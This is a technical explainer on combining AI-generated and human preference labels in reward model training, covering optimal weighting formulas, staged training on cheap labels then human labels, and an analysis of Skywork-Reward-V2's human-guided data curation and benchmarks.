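Suppose that training has to estimate one number $\theta$, such as how often people prefer a summary that mentions the writer's question. The human labels give an estimate $\hat\theta_h$ with variance $v_h$ and no bias, because people's preferences are the target. The AI labels give an estimate $\hat\theta_a$ with variance $v_a$ that is off by $b$ on average. A developer who gives the AI labels a share $w$ gets

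$$\hat\theta = (1 - w)\,\hat\theta_h + w\,\hat\theta_a$$

If the random errors of the two sources are independent, the expected squared error is

$$E(w) = (1 - w)^2 v_h + w^2 (v_a + b^2)$$

The first term is the noise left in the human labels, and the second is the noise and bias that come in with the AI labels. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(1 - w)\,v_h = w\,(v_a + b^2)$, and so the best share is

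$$w^* = \frac{v_h}{v_h + v_a + b^2}$$

*Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (Zhang, Ham and Jasin, 2026) derives the same formula for companies that want to reuse old experiments when they estimate the effect of a new one. At $w^*$, the error is $(1 - w^*)\,v_h$, so the best share is also the fraction of the error that the AI labels remove. Because $E(w)$ is a parabola, the AI labels reduce the error at any share below $2w^*$ and increase it above that.

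The formula also applies to the Bradley–Terry loss. For pairs of the same kind, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the weighted average of the targets. The AI labels' share of the loss weight on those pairs is therefore also their share of the estimate.

Suppose every label has a variance of 1, and the judge labels 100,000 pairs with a bias of 0.03. Then $v_a$ is 0.00001 and $b^2$ is 0.0009. With 1,000 human labels, $v_h$ is 0.001 and the best AI share is $0.001 / 0.00191$, or 52%. With 10,000 human labels, $v_h$ is 0.0001 and the best share is $0.0001 / 0.00101$, or 10%. Errors in the table are scaled so that the squared error of the human labels alone is 1. Plain pooling gives every label the same weight.

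| Human labels | Best AI share | Error at the best share | Share above which AI labels do harm | AI share in plain pooling | Error in plain pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% | 0.48 | none | 99% | 0.89 |
| 3,000 | 27% | 0.73 | 54% | 97% | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.90 | 20% | 91% | 7.5 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 0.99 | 2% | 50% | 23 |

The best share of weight for AI labels depends on the number of human labels. A developer who chose a 52% share by tuning with 1,000 human labels, and kept it after collecting 10,000, would have 2.7 times the error of the human labels alone. A 10% share with only 1,000 human labels would still remove 18% of the error, although the best share would remove 52%. A developer unsure of the bias therefore risks less error by giving AI labels too little weight than too much.

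In the formula, the AI labels count as much as $1/(v_a + b^2)$ human labels, which is about 1,100 in the example. Doubling the AI labels to 200,000 adds the equivalent of only six more human labels, because almost all of their error is bias, which stays the same. However many pairs the judge labels, they can't count as more than $1/b^2$ human labels. At the prices in Google's study, the first 1,000 AI labels cost \$60 and are equivalent to 526 human labels, which would cost about \$350. The next 99,000 cost \$5,940 and add the equivalent of another 573. Collecting far more AI labels therefore helps mainly while human labels are scarce.

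A bias of 0.03 is also optimistic. When people split evenly, a preference label has a standard deviation of 0.5, so this bias shifts how often a response wins by only 1.5 percentage points. The judge in the earlier example, which gives longer answers a probability of 0.7 where people would split evenly, has a bias of 0.4 on this scale. All its labels together are worth about six human labels for estimating how much people like length.

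OpenAI's 92,000 human labels put the Google study close to the last row of the table, which predicts that AI labels add almost nothing and that equal weighting does harm. The study's result fits the first prediction, but the harm was much smaller than the table suggests, if there was any. One reason is that the table treats all the human labels as evidence about one number. A real reward model learns thousands of things, and it has only a handful of relevant human labels for many of them. The best AI share would be high for a rare kind of post and close to zero for a common one, so a single ratio is a compromise even within one dataset.

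Experiments with other kinds of model support the general pattern. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, trained classifiers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, with IMDB reviews as the real data and Rotten Tomatoes reviews as the cheap substitute. A well-weighted mixture did better than either source alone, but adding more of the substitute without weights could make the classifier worse. In their analysis of a simple average, the error of unweighted pooling approaches the squared bias as the amount of substitute data grows, so the real data ends up contributing nothing.

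*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar crossover in the Bradley–Terry model itself. The task is to score a fixed list of $N$ items, such as competing chatbots, from many AI comparisons and $n$ human ones. Using only the human comparisons gives an expected excess loss of $(N - 1)/(2n)$, since there are $N - 1$ free scores to estimate. Using the scores that the AI judges share, and the human comparisons only to rescale them, leaves one number to estimate. The expected excess loss is then $1/(2n) + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the loss due to the judges' disagreement with people. With 20 items and $\Delta = 0.002$, this second method is better up to 4,500 human comparisons and worse beyond that. The calculation assumes that the AI scores are known exactly, and a neural reward model has no fixed list of items, so only the shape of the trade-off carries over to reward model training.

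### Choosing the share without knowing the bias

A developer needs to know $b$ to use the formula for $w^*$, and can't work it out from the judge's rate of agreement with people. A judge that agrees with people on 78% of pairs may disagree at random on the rest, in which case $b$ is close to zero, or it may favour the longer summary in all of them.

The difference between the two estimates gives some information about the bias, because its square, $(\hat\theta_h - \hat\theta_a)^2$, has an expected value of $v_h + v_a + b^2$, the denominator of $w^*$. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (2022) reviews methods that build on this, including one that plugs the squared difference into the formula. But the difference is noisy. With 1,000 human labels in the example, its standard deviation from sampling alone is 0.032, slightly more than the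 bias of 0.03 that the developer wants to detect. If chance makes the two estimates almost equal, the formula gives the AI labels nearly all the weight or even more than 100%. With 10,000 human labels, the standard deviation falls to about 0.01, small enough to detect the bias, but the AI labels are then less useful and can remove only 10% of the error.

Zhang and colleagues propose more cautious rules for when the bias is unknown. One pools bias estimates from many past experiments, which reduces overfitting to any single one. Another borrows at a fixed weight, and only if a statistical test indicates that the bias is small. A developer with several AI judges could treat them the same way. If the judges' errors ran in opposite directions, they could partly cancel out. But judges trained on similar data probably share many biases, which limits the gain.

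Jain and colleagues choose the weight by trying several and keeping the one with the lowest error on held-out real data. In their experiments, this came close to the best possible weight. They also propose estimating the best weight by training a few models on each source alone and fitting a formula that predicts the error of any mixture. For a reward model, the equivalent is to train at several mixing ratios and keep the one with the highest pairwise accuracy on held-out human labels. With 2,000 held-out pairs and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is about 0.9 points, so a one-point difference in accuracy between ratios could be noise. A bigger problem is that the ratio with the highest accuracy may not produce the best policy.

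### Accuracy against policy quality

Based on their own results, Lee and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy may not reflect how useful it is in reinforcement learning. On the harmlessness task, the reward model trained on human labels was more accurate, but the policy trained with AI labels was rated better. Accuracy and policy ratings also ranked two sets of AI labels for summarization in opposite orders. One set came from a short prompt asking PaLM 2 L which summary was better, and the other from a prompt that gave detailed rating instructions and asked it to reason first.

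| Labels for the reward model | Judge's agreement with people | Reward model accuracy | Win rate over baseline | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | n/a | 79.3% | 73% | 61% |
| PaLM 2 L, short prompt | 76.1% | 77.9% | 63% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 L, detailed prompt | 78.0% | 74.2% | 71% and 67% | 59% and 63% |
| PaLM 2 XS, detailed prompt | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |

The third row has two win rates because it appeared in two rating sessions. Labels from the short prompt agreed with people less often than labels from the detailed prompt, but the reward model trained on them agreed more often, by 3.7 points. Raters who compared the two policies directly preferred the one from the detailed prompt 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length. The preferred policy came from the labels that agreed more with people, even though its reward model was less accurate. Two policies are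 too few to establish a rule, as Lee and colleagues say.

The reward model trained on the smallest judge's labels (last row) was 7.8 points less accurate than the one trained on the large judge's, but its policy's win rate was only 3 points lower, which was not significant. After the adjustment for length, every policy in the table beat the baseline 59% to 63% of the time, although the reward models' accuracies ranged from 66% to 79%.

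Research on other reward models has found the same weak link between accuracy and policy quality. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a weak positive correlation between the two in a synthetic setting, and reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models against each of 13 reward models and measured the improvement with another reward model standing in for human judgment. The rank correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Because a reward model was the judge, the exact figures are weak evidence about human raters. The trends were similar with a GPT model as the judge.

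Shang and colleagues attribute the weak link between reward model accuracy and the outcome of training to how reinforcement learning uses rewards. Training makes a response more likely if its reward is above the policy's current average and less likely if it is below. Suppose the average is 1, and the reward model gives the better of two responses −1 and the worse one −0.5. Pairwise accuracy counts this as an error, but it usually does little harm because training makes both responses less likely. Giving 3 to a bad response that the policy often writes also counts as one error, but it can ruin the policy. Errors on responses that the policy almost never writes matter little. The researchers built a version of accuracy that doesn't count a misranking as an error when the rejected response scores below the average. It usually predicted the outcome better than plain accuracy did, though the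 correlation was still under 0.4.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks use pairs of responses from other models, while reinforcement learning applies the reward model only to the policy's own responses, so the estimated accuracy may also mislead when the two differ a lot. In Google's summarization task, the held-out pairs came from OpenAI's older models, and the policy was a PaLM 2 model. The accuracy figures therefore don't show whether a judge's labels generalise better or worse to the new summaries than the annotators' labels.

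How well a reward model's accuracy predicts its usefulness depends on how the developer uses it. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, finds that its accuracy scores strongly predict results in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, it also mattered whether the policy and the reward model came from the same base model. In Google's study, the judge, the reward models and the policies all belonged to the PaLM 2 family, so the results may not hold for a developer who combines models from different companies.

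Pairwise accuracy is useful for ruling out clearly bad mixing ratios, such as one that scores ten points below human-only training. Lee and colleagues hold that the real test of the remaining ratios is to run reinforcement learning with each and have people rate the resulting policies. Detecting a three-point difference takes about 3,500 comparisons per policy, so few developers can afford to test more than two or three ratios this way.

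## Training on cheap labels first and human labels last

A developer can train on the cheap labels first and the human labels afterwards, with no source weight. When human and AI pairs are pooled in one loss instead, both sources affect the reward model in every batch. Anthropic tried training in sequence in 2021, a year before Constitutional AI, with cheap labels from the public web.

### Preference model pretraining

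A typical set of human comparisons holds only thousands or tens of thousands of pairs. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) added a stage called preference model pretraining between ordinary language-model pretraining and fine-tuning on human feedback. In it, the model learns from millions of comparisons built from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. The labels came from votes and edits that people had made on those sites for their own reasons, not from an AI judge.

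Stack Exchange supplied 5.8 million pairs of answers to the same question. Each answer's score was the rounded base-2 logarithm of one plus its upvotes, with an extra point if the asker had accepted it. The higher-scoring answer counted as better. Reddit supplied 1.1 million pairs of comments, labelled by upvotes. Wikipedia supplied 1.4 million pairs from edits that reverted suspected vandalism, and the restored text counted as better.

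The model made one pass through this mixture at a tenth of the language-model pretraining learning rate, then trained on the smaller target set at a hundredth of the pretraining rate. Bai and colleagues used the same two rates, and one pass in each stage, for every reward model behind the assistant Anthropic trained with only human preference labels.

Askell and colleagues measured the benefit of the web stage on seven target sets: summary comparisons, a commonsense test and five sets of ethical judgments. With 500 target pairs, it clearly raised average accuracy for models above about a billion parameters and did little for smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped the large models, but less. The formula for the best AI share also predicts that cheap labels become less useful as human labels accumulate.

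The form of the web labels also affected accuracy. The researchers could pretrain on each ranked pair directly or convert it into two binary pairs. If answer A beat answer B, the binary version taught the model to prefer A tagged "GOOD" over A tagged "BAD", and B tagged "BAD" over B tagged "GOOD". Binary pretraining gave higher accuracy after fine-tuning, by an average of 5 points with 500 target pairs and 2 points with 5,000. The researchers suspected that ranked pretraining teaches a detailed ordering that fine-tuning then has to undo.

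One experiment tested this idea on an artificial task with 676 symbols in an arbitrary order. The first stage trained the model on a scrambled version of the order, with between 10 and 640 random swaps, and the last stage trained it on the true order. The last stage needed more pairs as the number of swaps increased, and with enough swaps the model learned more slowly than one with no first stage. By analogy, an AI judge whose ranking is close to people's should make a good first stage, while one that disagrees with them heavily could be worse than having no first stage.

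### What order does that a weight cannot

A reward model trained on a pooled loss compromises where AI and human labels conflict. If it instead trains on AI labels first and human labels last, the AI labels no longer affect the loss in the final stage, and with enough steps the model follows the human labels wherever the two conflict. To get the same result by weighting the sources in a pooled loss, a developer would have to set the AI weight close to zero, and the AI pairs would then teach the model very little about the prompts that people never labelled.

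The first stage still shapes the features, which are the properties of a text that the network has learned to compute, such as whether an answer addresses the question. Five hundred human pairs are probably too few to teach the network a new feature like this, but they may be enough to change how much an existing one affects the score.

How completely the human labels win depends on how long and how fast the last stage runs. Take one kind of pair, and suppose that the first stage left its reward gap at $\Delta_A$ while the human labels call for $\Delta_H$. With learning rate $\eta$, each step of the last stage moves the gap by $-\eta(\sigma(\Delta) - p_H)$, where $p_H$ is the average human target. Near $\Delta_H$, the bracket is roughly $s(\Delta - \Delta_H)$, where $s$ is the slope of the logistic function, about 0.25 for small gaps. Each step therefore removes a fraction $s\eta$ of the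 remaining distance. After $T$ steps,

$$\Delta_T \approx (1 - w)\,\Delta_H + w\,\Delta_A, \qquad w = e^{-s\eta T}$$

This is a weighted average of the gaps that the two sets of labels would each produce alone, so $w$ acts as a hidden AI share. With the earlier judge that favours longer answers, the first stage leaves a gap of 0.85 in favour of length, while the human labels alone would give a gap of 0.

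| Learning rate × steps ($\eta T$) | Hidden AI share | Remaining gap in favour of length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.85 |
| 2 | 61% | 0.51 |
| 4 | 37% | 0.31 |
| 8 | 14% | 0.11 |
| 16 | 2% | 0.02 |

Halving the learning rate has the same effect as stopping halfway. The units apply only to this one-number model, but the trade-off also applies to neural networks.

A recipe tuned on one set of human labels can therefore give a very different mixture on another. In the earlier example, with a judge biased by 0.03, the best AI share was 52% with 1,000 human labels ($\eta T = 2.6$) and 10% with 10,000 ($\eta T = 9.2$). A developer who tunes one pass over 1,000 labels and then makes one pass over 10,000, at the same learning rate and batch size, raises $\eta T$ to 26 and cuts the AI share to about 0.1%. The AI labels then have almost no influence, though losing them matters little with 10,000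 human labels. A developer who tunes on 10,000 labels and then trains on 1,000 gets an AI share of 79% when 52% would be best.

The hidden share also differs between kinds of pair. A kind that makes up a fraction $f$ of the human set gets only that fraction of the updates, so its AI share is $e^{-s\eta T f}$. At $\eta T = 16$, a kind that fills half the human set keeps 14% of the AI labels' influence, and one that fills a hundredth of it keeps 96%. A single source weight gives both kinds the same share if the two sources cover them in the same proportions. Training on human labels last is useful here because the best AI share is high where human labels are rare. The calculation treats the kinds as independent, but in a real network, training on one kind also changes predictions for the others.

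### Larger first stages

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, scaled up the web stage to 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and models of up to 72 billion parameters. They chose Stack Exchange because a smaller model trained on 800,000 of its pairs did better on all five benchmarks than one trained on the same number from Reddit or Quora. They then fine-tuned models with and without this first stage on three preference sets. Trained annotators labelled the smallest set, HelpSteer2, but the two larger sets contain AI labels, so only HelpSteer2 cleanly tests putting human labels last. The table gives the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy without and with the first stage, adjusted for length and formatting.

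| Test | HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | UltraFeedback (100,000) | RLHFlow (800,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 60.8% → 69.3% | 67.3% → 70.2% | 72.2% → 73.5% |
| Mathematics | 69.9% → 77.2% | 72.8% → 78.2% | 79.4% → 83.0% |
| Votes by Arena users | 64.8% → 66.7% | 65.1% → 66.9% | 68.1% → 68.9% |
| Well-written but flawed answers | 83.1% → 89.8% | 87.3% → 88.1% | 87.9% → 87.5% |

In the last row, the first stage alone brought the model to around 90%. Fine-tuning on HelpSteer2's 7,000 pairs preserved that skill, but after RLHFlow's 800,000 pairs the model scored about the same as one that had never seen the Stack Exchange votes. The length of the second stage would produce this pattern if it acted as a hidden mixing ratio. At the batch size Wang and colleagues used, one pass over HelpSteer2 takes about 55 steps, against about 1,560 for RLHFlow. They also let every run make at least two passes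 and kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out pairs from the same set. But the three sets differ in content as well as size, so the differences can't all be attributed to length of training.

The gain on Arena votes is small in every column, and here the sources seem to conflict. As the first stage grew, the model relied less on length and favoured more concise answers, while some tests of subjective preference reward long ones. The first stage did improve the policy, however. Wang and colleagues trained two reward models on their own preference data, one with the Stack Exchange stage and one without, and ran reinforcement learning against each. The policy scored 64.5 on their internal coding test with the first stage and 56.6 without it, and 71.4 and 70.3 on open-ended questions.

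Pairwise accuracy can miss the benefit of training on cheap labels first. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a first stage with labels that need no judge. The reward model sees a reference response and two candidates, and learns to score the candidate from the same language model as the reference above the one from a different model. Human rankings of responses come in the last stage. Without the first stage, the reward model's accuracy on preference tests stayed competitive, but the policies trained against it got worse. An 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 56.5 on 20 benchmarks before reinforcement learning, 60.8 after training against the version without the first stage, and 63.2 after training against the full version.

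These experiments show that a first stage on cheap labels helps, but not that it works better than pooling those labels with the rest, because the runs without a first stage didn't use the cheap labels.

### Reward models that learn from AI labels first

A developer with an AI judge would want the same sequence with AI labels in place of web votes. Two published recipes come close to this. Cohere first trained the reward model for *Command A* on about 4 million lower-quality pairs, which it had relabelled with an ensemble of other reward models. It then trained on about 350,000 high-quality pairs, in small batches of 16 and at a lower learning rate. According to *Command A* (2025), some labels in this last stage came from the strength of people's preferences, some came from model ensembles, and some were constants of 0.999 for the most trusted pairs and 0.5 for ties. The loss for a target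 of 0.999 is lowest at a reward gap of 6.9, so the most trusted labels pushed the model toward a large gap.

Cohere also moved pairs to the first stage when an ensemble's label contradicted the human annotation, so that the model could still learn from the doubtful labels before training on more reliable ones. If Cohere had pooled all the pairs at equal weight, the high-quality pairs would have made up only 8% of the loss.

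The music reward model in *CMI-RewardBench* trains on AI and human labels in separate stages. The first stage runs for 2,000 steps of 48 pseudo-labelled pairs, or 96,000 draws, and excludes ties. The last stage uses 6,647 human-annotated samples, which include both pairs and single responses rated from 1 to 5. In a single pool with equal weights, the human samples would be about 6% of the total.

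Other recent models use stages for different reasons. *GRAM* (2025) first trains the model to write two responses to a prompt, without using preference labels. *VA-Judger* (2026), a reward model for video with sound, moves from easy pairs to hard ones and finishes with reinforcement learning on 9,136 human-annotated hard pairs. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), human labeling comes before AI labeling, but this is the order for building the dataset, not for training.

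A fair test of order would compare training on the same human and AI pairs with AI first, with human first, and with both pooled at a tuned ratio. The *Command A* and *CMI-RewardBench* recipes don't isolate the effect of order, since each follows only one order and changes the batch size, learning rate or form of the labels between stages. Work on learning weights from a trusted set, covered later, directly compares that method with pretraining followed by fine-tuning and includes a theorem about the two.

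### Errors that survive the last stage

The main risk is that a short last stage fits the human pairs without correcting what the model learned before. Suppose the first stage taught the model to score longer answers 0.85 higher, and a person prefers the shorter answer in some pair. The preferred answer starts 0.85 behind, and the gradient has size 0.70. The network can reduce the loss by weakening its preference for length or by memorising details of this pair. If memorisation raises the preferred answer's relative score by 4, that answer leads by 3.15 and the gradient falls to 0.04. Further training on the pair then barely changes the length preference, so the model still favours long answers on new prompts.

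Training for more passes over a small set of human labels increases memorisation. Cohere's reward models collapsed when they saw the same data a second time, which is partly why the company trained in two stages. But one pass over a few thousand pairs may be too little to correct an error the model learned strongly from the cheap labels. A lower learning rate limits memorisation but also slows the correction.

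Askell and colleagues found that pretraining on web pairs with the preference loss alone helped when there were few target pairs, but hurt as the number grew. They guessed that this loss alone teaches shallow features such as length or word frequency. Pretraining helped consistently when they added a second loss, which trained the model to predict the text of the better response. Adding this loss might also prevent harm from a first stage on AI labels, though their experiments covered only web data.

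Length bias is slow to unlearn, even with millions of training pairs. Early in the Stack Exchange stage, Wang and colleagues' model was right on 82% of pairs where people had preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% where they had preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the pairs where people preferred the shorter answer then rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs. If a final stage of training on human labels corrects length bias at a similar pace, a few thousand pairs will correct little of it.

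Held-out pairs from the same human set can hide the problem, because people usually prefer the longer answer and a model that favours length gets those pairs right. Wang's team split the held-out pairs by whether people preferred the longer or the shorter answer. A developer can do the same and track accuracy on both groups through the last stage. If accuracy rises on the human training pairs but stays flat on the held-out pairs where people preferred the shorter answer, the model is probably memorising. More passes won't help then, but adding human pairs in which the shorter answer wins might.

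## Human labels used to guide AI labelling in Skywork-Reward-V2

A developer can also use human labels before training to improve the AI labels. Skywork AI, a Chinese company, did this in July 2025 for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a family of eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It gathered 40 million preference pairs, called SynPref-40M, from more than 40 public sources. More than 99% of the pairs contain text written by language models. After checking the pairs, Skywork AI kept 26 million and trained seven of the models on them with the plain Bradley–Terry loss. The eighth model also trained on pairs from the discarded 14 million, with their labels reversed.

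### What people verified

The project started with 80,000 pairs that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) had selected from public datasets for the company's earlier reward models, described in *Skywork-Reward*. For each pair, language models first wrote a short description covering the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a user would want from the answer, and a guideline for judging that pair. An annotator then read the conversation, both responses and the description, and decided which response was better. Annotators had to search the web to check factual claims and run code to test it. They could consult chatbots such as GPT-4o and Gemini but had to make the final decision themselves. They gave priority to pairs with a fairly objective answer, and discarded pairs when they couldn't tell which response was better.

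Fewer than 20 people, including some of the researchers, labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 pairs in total, at an estimated cost of \$0.10 to \$0.70 per pair. The researchers say only that fewer than 500,000 pairs were fully verified, which would still be under 2% of the training data.

### How the human labels guided the judges

The team called the human-verified pairs the gold set and the AI-labelled pairs the silver set, and built up both over eight rounds. Each round began with training a reward model on the silver set and testing it on the gold set. Let $p$ be the probability that the reward model gives to the response people chose in a gold pair. The team then searched a pool of unverified public pairs for the $k$ most similar ones, where

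$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1 - p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Each wrong prediction by the reward model added eight new pairs, a low-confidence correct one ($p = 0.6$) added four, and a high-confidence correct one ($p = 0.9$) added one. The new pairs therefore came mostly from areas where the model was weak.

Several language models labelled each new pair. The team searched the gold set for similar pairs and put up to eight of them, with their human labels, into the prompt as examples. It combined each model's repeated answers, then combined the results across models. The team then added the newly labelled pairs to the silver set for the next round. The eight rounds covered about a million pairs in total.

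To see how much the guidance helped, the researchers relabelled the gold set by several methods and measured agreement with its original labels. Judges with no human guidance agreed on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. The full method, with human curation and retrieved examples, reached 93% and 84%. People working without AI tools reached 81% and 76%. These figures probably overstate how well the full method works, because the people who made the gold labels had used AI-written guidelines, and the retrieved examples came from the same gold set.

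### Filtering the remaining pairs

About 39 million pairs remained, each with a label from its original dataset. These labels came from AI judges or automatic rules, because the researchers had put every pair with an original human label into the earlier rounds. The team checked the labels with two reward models. The "best" model came from the eight rounds and had trained on AI labels made with human guidance. The "gold" model had trained only on human-verified pairs.

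If the best model preferred the same response as the original label, the team did not relabel the pair. If it disagreed, AI judges labelled the pair, again with similar gold pairs in the prompt. A pair stayed in the dataset only if the gold model agreed with its original label and either the best model or the judges agreed too. About 5 million pairs passed this check without new labelling.

The researchers then asked people about samples of the kept and rejected pairs. People agreed with 86% of the kept labels, and for 92% of the rejected pairs they preferred the reverse of the original label. When the team filtered with the company's two earlier reward models instead, these figures were 71% and 60%. The gold model, which trained only on human-verified labels, was a better filter on its own (84% and 88%) than the best model (78% and 79%). If the people in this test followed the same protocol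 as the gold annotators, the test favoured the gold model. The researchers gave no benchmark scores for the gold model, so it is unclear how well a reward model trained on the human-verified pairs alone would have done.

If these rates held for all 26 million kept pairs and all 14 million discarded ones, people would agree with only about 59% of the original labels. When the researchers added 12 million unfiltered pairs to the seed data, the reward model did no better than with the seed data alone. Many of the errors were probably systematic, because random errors should have averaged out over 12 million pairs.

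### Filtering as a weight of 0 or 1

In the weighted sum over all pairs, a dropped pair has weight $w_i = 0$ and a kept pair has weight 1. Reversing a label leaves the weight at 1 and changes the target $p_i$ from 1 to 0. Giving the pair a weight of −1 instead would push the reward gap $\Delta$ in the same direction, but with a different gradient. With the reversed label, the gradient is $\sigma(\Delta)$, which shrinks toward 0 as the model comes to prefer the other response. With a weight of −1, it is $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$, which grows toward 1, so training would widen the gap without limit.

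If the gold set holds 100,000 pairs and every pair counts equally, the human labels carry only 0.4% of the direct weight in training. They mostly influence the reward model through the AI labels they helped to produce or remove. Good examples in the prompt can reduce a judge's bias, whereas a source weight can only limit the damage from it. The labels of the earlier judge that favours longer answers were together worth about six human labels on the question of length. If worked examples reduced how often it prefers the longer answer from 70% to 55%, its bias on the earlier scale would fall from 0.4 to 0.1, and its labels could together be worth up to 100 human ones.

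Filtering by agreement loses information on pairs where people disagree. Suppose that 60% of people prefer the first response in each of a thousand similar pairs, and that the existing labels reflect this split. A reward model that has learned the split correctly still favours the first response in every pair, so filtering removes the 400 labels that favour the second. The remaining labels all favour the first, as they do when a developer rounds a judge's probabilities. Reversing the 400 labels also leaves every label favouring the first response. Skywork's researchers acknowledge that their protocol may miss minority preferences.

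The filter also can't remove a bias that the gold model shares. If the annotators preferred long answers and the gold model learned this preference, the filter would reject correct labels that favour short ones. It also gives every pair it keeps the same weight, whether the gold model's preference is weak or strong. Methods covered later avoid this by learning weights between 0 and 1 from a trusted set.

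### Ablations of human and AI curation

The most informative experiment repeats the eight rounds with no human annotation, using only AI judges and the best reward model to filter the same pairs. The scores are averages over reward model benchmarks.

| Curation of the pairs | Seed data | After round 1 | After round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| AI only, rejected pairs dropped | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
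| AI only, rejected pairs reversed | 70.5 | 71.0 | 74.5 |
| Human and AI, rejected pairs dropped | 71.0 | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| Human and AI, rejected pairs reversed | 73.0 | 77.0 | 83.0 |

AI curation alone scored 2 points higher than no curation, and human and AI curation together scored almost 7 points higher. Reversing the labels of the rejected pairs added another 4 points with human guidance but almost nothing without it, presumably because the AI-only filter too often selected the wrong labels to reverse.

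The filtered sets were smaller than the unfiltered one, so dataset size can't explain the gain from dropping pairs. The human-guided sets include the gold pairs, so some of their gain may come from training on human-verified labels rather than from better AI labels. The AI-only filter may also have had some human help, because it appears to use the best reward model from each round, which had learned from human-guided labels. If so, the benefit of human guidance would be larger than the table shows.

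A smaller experiment within the first round measured the effect of each step separately. Filtering new pairs with AI judges alone raised the score of a reward model trained on the seed data by 0.1 points, and human curation raised it by 2.3. Judges given similar human-labelled pairs in their prompts did 0.9 points better than judges without them.

What the researchers call human curation depends heavily on AI, as another comparison shows.

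| What annotators had | Average score | Gain over seed data |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also the AI-written description | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also web search, chatbots and the full protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Each group of annotated pairs came from a different subset of the data, and reward models trained on these subsets before the experiment differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from people working alone is within that variation, and not much larger than the gain from AI judges alone. Most of the improvement came from people who could check facts, run code and read an AI's analysis before deciding. The experiment is good evidence for giving people this help, but weak evidence that a human label made without it is worth more than an AI label.

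Adding uncurated data also helped little in other tests. A reward model trained on all the popular public preference datasets together averaged 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 of a model trained on the best single dataset. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on only 290,000 curated pairs outperformed the best earlier open reward model. The researchers didn't compare filtering with a weighted loss on the same human and AI pairs, so their results don't show which works better.

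### The 1.7-billion-parameter model and its benchmarks

The researchers claim that, on average, their 1.7-billion-parameter model beats the best earlier open reward model, the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B. The table gives both models' scores on all seven benchmarks, along with those of the largest Skywork model trained on the 26 million pairs and of the AI judges voting together.

| Benchmark | What decides the right answer | Earlier 70B | Skywork 1.7B | Skywork 8B | AI judges |
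|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Semi-automatic pairs with human checks | 95.1 | 90.3 | 96.4 | 93.9 |
| RewardBench 2 | Varies by task | 76.5 | 68.3 | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| PPE Preference | Votes by Arena users | 64.2 | 67.6 | 77.3 | 75.7 |
| PPE Correctness | Checkable answers | 64.4 | 70.5 | 83.4 | 89.6 |
| RMB | GPT-4 ratings with human checks | 70.5 | 78.1 | 86.4 | 82.6 |
| RM-Bench | Errors introduced into one response | 75.4 | 78.7 | 92.8 | 89.0 |
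| JudgeBench | Checkable answers | 70.2 | 72.9 | 80.0 | 87.8 |
| Average | | 73.8 | 75.2 | 85.8 | 86.0 |

The claim is correct, but the margin is only 1.4 points. The small model wins on five benchmarks and loses on two, including *RewardBench 2*, where it is 8.2 points behind. That benchmark uses new prompts written by people, and its scores predict best-of-N results well, so it is probably the most useful of the seven. The choice of base model made a larger difference than this margin. With the same 26 million pairs, a reward model built on Qwen3 8B averaged 79.3, and one on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 85.8.

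Of the seven benchmarks, only PPE Preference takes its labels directly from people's choices. The 8-billion-parameter reward model has its biggest lead on RMB, where GPT-4 rated the responses. GPT-4o was among Skywork's judges, so part of that lead may reflect a tendency of GPT-4 and GPT-4o to give similar ratings. The judges as a group, which supplied most of the reward model's guided labels, beat it on the two benchmarks with checkable answers and lost to it on the other five.

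A reward model also scores higher on a benchmark when its training labels come from the same source. Among the public datasets that the researchers tested one at a time, 100,000 Arena votes gave the highest score on PPE Preference, 69.4, but an overall average of only 61.7. Because most benchmark labels don't come directly from people, the researchers also tested agreement with people on a private set of pairs. The 1.7-billion-parameter model agreed with them 71.0% of the time, GPT-4o 74.3%, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model 81.2%. The researchers did not include the earlier 70-billion-parameter model in this test.

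Zhilin Wang (2025), who worked on NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, found such large gains on every benchmark suspicious in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*. He pointed out that Skywork had not released its training data and that test pairs might have leaked into it. Skywork's team had removed any pair that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt, though a paraphrased question would pass a filter that matches exact wording. A stricter check later found no further contamination.

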